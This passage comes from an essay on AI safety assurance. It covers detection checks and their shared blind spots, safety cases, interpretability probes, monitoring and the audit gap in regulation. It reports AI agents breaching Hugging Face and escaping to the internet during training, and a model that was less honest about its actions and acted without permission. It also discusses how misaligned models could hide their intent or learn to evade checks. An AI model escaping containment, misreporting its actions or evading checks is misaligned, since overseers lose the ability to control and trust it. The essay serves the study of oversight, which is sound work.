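Another reply is that even if some future attempt has to succeed the first time, earlier experience may still help. Suppose ten different causes could each ruin the attempt, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being present. The attempt then has an 11 per cent chance of success. If earlier failures lead developers to remove eight of the causes, the chance rises to 64 per cent. That is a large improvement, but nobody should risk everyone's lives on those odds. There may also be no single critical attempt, only a long series in which the stakes rise and each step gives some warning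 about the next.

Limited use can reveal failures that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. A small number of employees used it and encountered new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The company saw this experience as support for releasing models in stages.

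That is trial and error working as it should, but it depends on errors doing little harm at the trial stage. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the breach of Hugging Face. Those agents caused the damage during a test, before any release.

Wentworth's research advice also leaves out the worlds in between, where trial and error works only if someone builds good enough ways to detect failures. If such worlds are likely, improving detection may be among the most useful things a developer can do.

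### The case for many imperfect checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for those worlds. It covers early AGI systems, with roughly the abilities of a human expert in some important fields. Developers would accept that they may build a misaligned model by accident, and would put most of their effort into detecting the misalignment. They would run about half a dozen kinds of check, including red-teaming, monitoring after release and searching the model's internal workings for signs of misalignment. After a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back as far as necessary in training and try again.

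The plan relies on guesses that the warning signs will stop after fairly few attempts and that a model which no longer sets off any check is very likely to be aligned.

The best argument for the second guess is how much a misaligned model would have to do to avoid detection. It would need to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or internal numbers. It would also have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones, while people nearly as capable as the model spot-checked its work. Each may be possible, but Anthropic doubts that a model of this level could do all of them at once.

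Anthropic added in 2025 that essentially no natural case of misalignment had been clearly impossible to catch with thorough testing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count could not include faults that no known method can detect. OpenAI's tests missed the failures it met in limited use, but those failures do not refute the observation, because somebody who had thought of them could have written a test.

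OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks much like one round of trial and error. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it acted without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning. If the next version passes those tests, it may have become more honest, or it may only have become better at passing them.

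Anthropic admits that each time developers catch a warning sign, change the training and try again, they favour models that the checks do not catch. It thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might repeat this cycle thousands of times without much harm, but one with only two or three checks might be in trouble after a handful of repeats. It also admits that this trial-and-error plan largely gives up on principled arguments for safety that would justify high confidence. Anthropic expects the plan to stop working for systems that reason much better than people, because such systems may find ways round the checks that no human tester would think of.

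### When the checks share a blind spot

Suppose a developer has five checks and each misses 20 per cent of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all five miss a given serious fault is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. If they all miss the same faults, the chance is still 20 per cent, because the last four checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Real checks probably fall in between. The table is based on the assumption that every check misses a certain share of the faults, the same ones each time, and that the checks miss the remaining faults independently of one another. In every row, each check misses 20 per cent of all faults.

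| Share of faults in the common blind spot | Missed by all five checks | Missed by all of ten such checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the five checks share a blind spot that covers only 1 per cent of faults, together they miss more than 30 times as many faults, and doubling the number of checks hardly helps. Adding a mediocre check that works differently helps more. In the third row, one extra check that independently finds half of all faults, including half of those in the blind spot, would cut the share of faults missed from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

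Checks can share a blind spot if, for example, they all rely on the model's written reasoning, on the same language model as judge, or on test environments that the model recognises. A developer can look for this by running all five of her checks on the same 100 planted faults. If the checks were independent, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all five missed the same fault, so even one such miss should make her suspect a shared blind spot. Anthropic proposes a harder test, in which researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeeded, that would show that the checks are inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence that the checks work, since the researchers can try very few of the possible misaligned models.

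Dependence between the checks matters even more when the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and each of five checks misses 20 per cent of misaligned models. If the checks are independent, a model that passes all five has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being misaligned. If they all miss the same 20 per cent, the chance is about 64 per cent.

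A long run of failures suggests that the developer's method rarely produces aligned models. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, the two figures become 3 and 95 per cent. Thirty failures in a row would then happen about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if one attempt in ten worked. So a developer whose thirty-first model finally passes should trust it less than if her first model had passed, even if the checks are just as good.

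### What other engineers ask for

Aircraft makers do not rely on arguments from trial and error. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an approach in which testing confirms a belief that engineers already hold because they understand the design.

Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are circumstances that could well lead to harm. In one method, they consider what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie" and "is biased" to the list. The engineers then change the design to remove each hazard or reduce its effect. If fire is a hazard, for example, they can remove the fuel or add sprinklers. Adding sprinklers creates a new hazard, because they may not work.

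From this they write requirements, which describe what the system must achieve in the world, and specifications, which describe how it will do so. They have to show that the specifications meet the requirements, that the finished system meets the specifications, and that anything else in the system does no harm. Every step relies on assumptions about the system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby say that mistakes are often most likely in these assumptions.

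They think trained models cannot yet be understood well enough, so they advise engineers to surround a model with simpler systems. But a simple system cannot always recognise a dangerous output. In a driverless car, for example, a safety system that prevents collisions has to detect other cars, which takes another trained model.

Trial and error has a place in this approach too. Airlines and manufacturers report and investigate every incident, because a minor failure may precede a catastrophic one. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and 2020 after two had crashed. Aviation rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so most faults give a warning first. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think recovering from failures is acceptable as the main strategy where a failure would be irreversible, but they would still look for early warnings and near misses. They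 tentatively suggest that threats to human existence might call for failure rates as low as one in a trillion, which no test could confirm.

### Building a safety case

Engineers write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

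A safety case has claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Suppose the insurance company wants to show that no test of its claims assistant can affect a real customer. That is the top claim, and it rests on two smaller ones, either of which would be enough:

- The test environment has no route to the outside. The evidence is an engineer's list of connections, with a failed attempt to use each one.
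- A filter would hold any letter or payment that did get out. The evidence is 200 dummy letters, all of which it held.

Suppose the company allows a 2 per cent chance that the claim about the environment is false and a 10 per cent chance that the claim about the filter is false. The chance that both barriers fail is 0.2 per cent if the two doubts are independent, but could be as high as 2 per cent if they are related.

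A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail. It may contradict a claim, as an open connection would. It may weaken the evidence, as it would if all 200 dummy letters had the same address. Or it may undermine the reasoning. If the people who tested the connections and the people who built the filter worked from the same list, a connection missing from that list could get past both barriers. The company can answer this defeater by recording everything that leaves the network for a few weeks. If it can't, it should use the 2 per cent figure. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no credible defeater is left. They also want people to deliberately argue against the case.

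Suppose a test sends a rejection letter to a real customer. The letter got past both barriers, so the company has to withdraw both smaller claims, and the top claim with them. Closing the mail connection answers one defeater, but to restore the case the company also needs a new list of connections from an independent source and a new test of the filter. Even then, it might put its doubts about the two smaller claims at 20 and 30 per cent. Multiplying them would give 6 per cent, but the barriers have just failed together, so 20 per cent is the safer figure.

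The written case also shows which other arguments relied on isolation, such as the one for unsupervised overnight runs, and the company has to reopen those too. It doesn't have to reopen a claim that the assistant calculates payments correctly, unless that claim relied on the same environment.

However, a safety case does not improve the evidence in it. If the evidence for a claim is 200 clean tests, the rule of three still applies, and the filter could be letting through one letter in 67.

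### What evidence besides testing can support

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe. To detect deception, researchers record these numbers during answers they know to be honest or deceptive, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

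Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive. The probe is good enough for choosing which answers to inspect more closely. Its results would be strong evidence that a model is honest only if the model's internal states during deception resemble those in the examples used to train the probe.

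More ambitious interpretability has had mixed results. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal numbers into features that people can understand, did worse than simple probes in several studies and no better than a random baseline in one. However, Seth and Sankarapu cite work on reasoning models in which a probe showed the model's inclination to refuse a request falling sharply just before it answered, a drop nobody could have seen from the answer. Interpretability can add a check with different blind spots from behavioural tests, but it can't yet show that a model has no hidden aim.

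Formal verification gives much firmer results, but only on narrow questions. It uses mathematical proof to cover every case at once, as Dijkstra wanted. The insurer could prove that its payment program never pays more than £500 without a person's approval, whatever the assistant asks for. The proof would not rule out 20 payments of £500 to the same fraudster, unless someone had thought to prohibit that in the specification. Some researchers hope to extend such guarantees to whole AI systems, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider those proposals speculative.

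Limits on access support claims about what a model could do even if it were badly misaligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI also runs them with restricted privileges on isolated virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. These claims are true only while the barriers work, and OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face breach that nobody should rely on barriers alone to contain a highly capable model. The limits also become harder to keep once people use the model. OpenAI gives the models its employees use more access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, because the models could do little useful work otherwise.

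Monitoring supports claims about how long a failure can last. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity throughout its output and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and allows staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a real problem might continue for an hour.

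OpenAI did better in September, when an agent in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. Although the agent still got out, this is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July breach, because nobody had designed the monitoring around the September escape. OpenAI can now also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. With delays like these, the company can reasonably claim that it would interrupt an intrusion that takes many hours, but something could still leave in the first ten minutes.

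### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning one that trains a model at the limit of current abilities. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

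The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the guidelines' details. Developers should use both AI agents and people to clean up their training tasks, and should attack every service that a model could reach during training. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. They should also measure how often models recognise tests, and set in advance a level at which training has to stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

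Two of OpenAI's recommendations relate directly to Wentworth's worry. One is that the automated graders that reward a model should not have access to its reasoning, which removes one incentive to hide bad intentions there. The other is that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. But graders can penalise only the attempts they detect, so this could teach a model to cheat less visibly.

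By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The reviewers it names are its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. thezvi was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully carried out. A company that writes and judges its own safety case has an incentive to find the defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) unconvincing, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the cases if independent reviewers could read them and add defeaters.

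### What the rules ask for and what tests can show

Laws on AI increasingly call for this sort of evidence, but not always in a form that anyone can supply. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access to a model that a rule implicitly requires and the access that independent evaluators have. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and discuss seven in detail. Each of the seven involves at least one kind of claim that outside evaluators cannot check with the access they normally get. Singapore's testing framework came closest to being fully checkable, because many of its claims are about things that tests can measure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI did worst, because it calls for assessments of catastrophic risk that outsiders cannot check with widely used tools.

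The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee certain systems can "correctly interpret" their output. The Act does not specify how accurate an interpretation has to be or how to verify it, so a developer might comply by providing a coloured chart of which words the model attended to, even if the chart explained very little.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a model has some ability, or to put a limit on its bias. They object to using such tests to support claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that has none.

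Passing tests is some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, since some models with one would fail to hide it. But a regulator who asks for proof of this wants the probability of a hidden objective to be very low, and nobody has a good way to measure how many such models would pass.

Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments in their survey against the original legal text, and they say that their ratings partly reflect a judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain. They also argue that the gap is growing, but say that they have not measured this growth.

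Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws should distinguish claims that tests can support from claims that something is absent from a model, and that outside evaluators should try adding internal evidence to their tests. In their pilot, a developer would claim that a model reliably does something, such as refusing a certain dangerous request. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see which ones the refusal depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would repeat all this on secure hardware, against minimum standards set in advance, and publish the result even if it was a failure. The simpler parts are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Seth and Sankarapu call the full procedure aspirational for the largest models.

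The objection they consider most serious is that this would replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. A probe can give the same result every time and still measure something irrelevant to safety. They answer that three lines of evidence are less likely to mislead than one, but this is true only to the extent that the three are independent. All three start from the same definition of a refusal, so they could all miss the same problem. Ordinary tests can also already detect refusals, so even a successful pilot would not show that the same methods can rule out a hidden objective.

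Seth and Sankarapu accept that the pilot may fail. If it does, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. The law could still require a developer to show that a model refuses certain requests, but it would not treat passing every test as proof that the model has no hidden objective.
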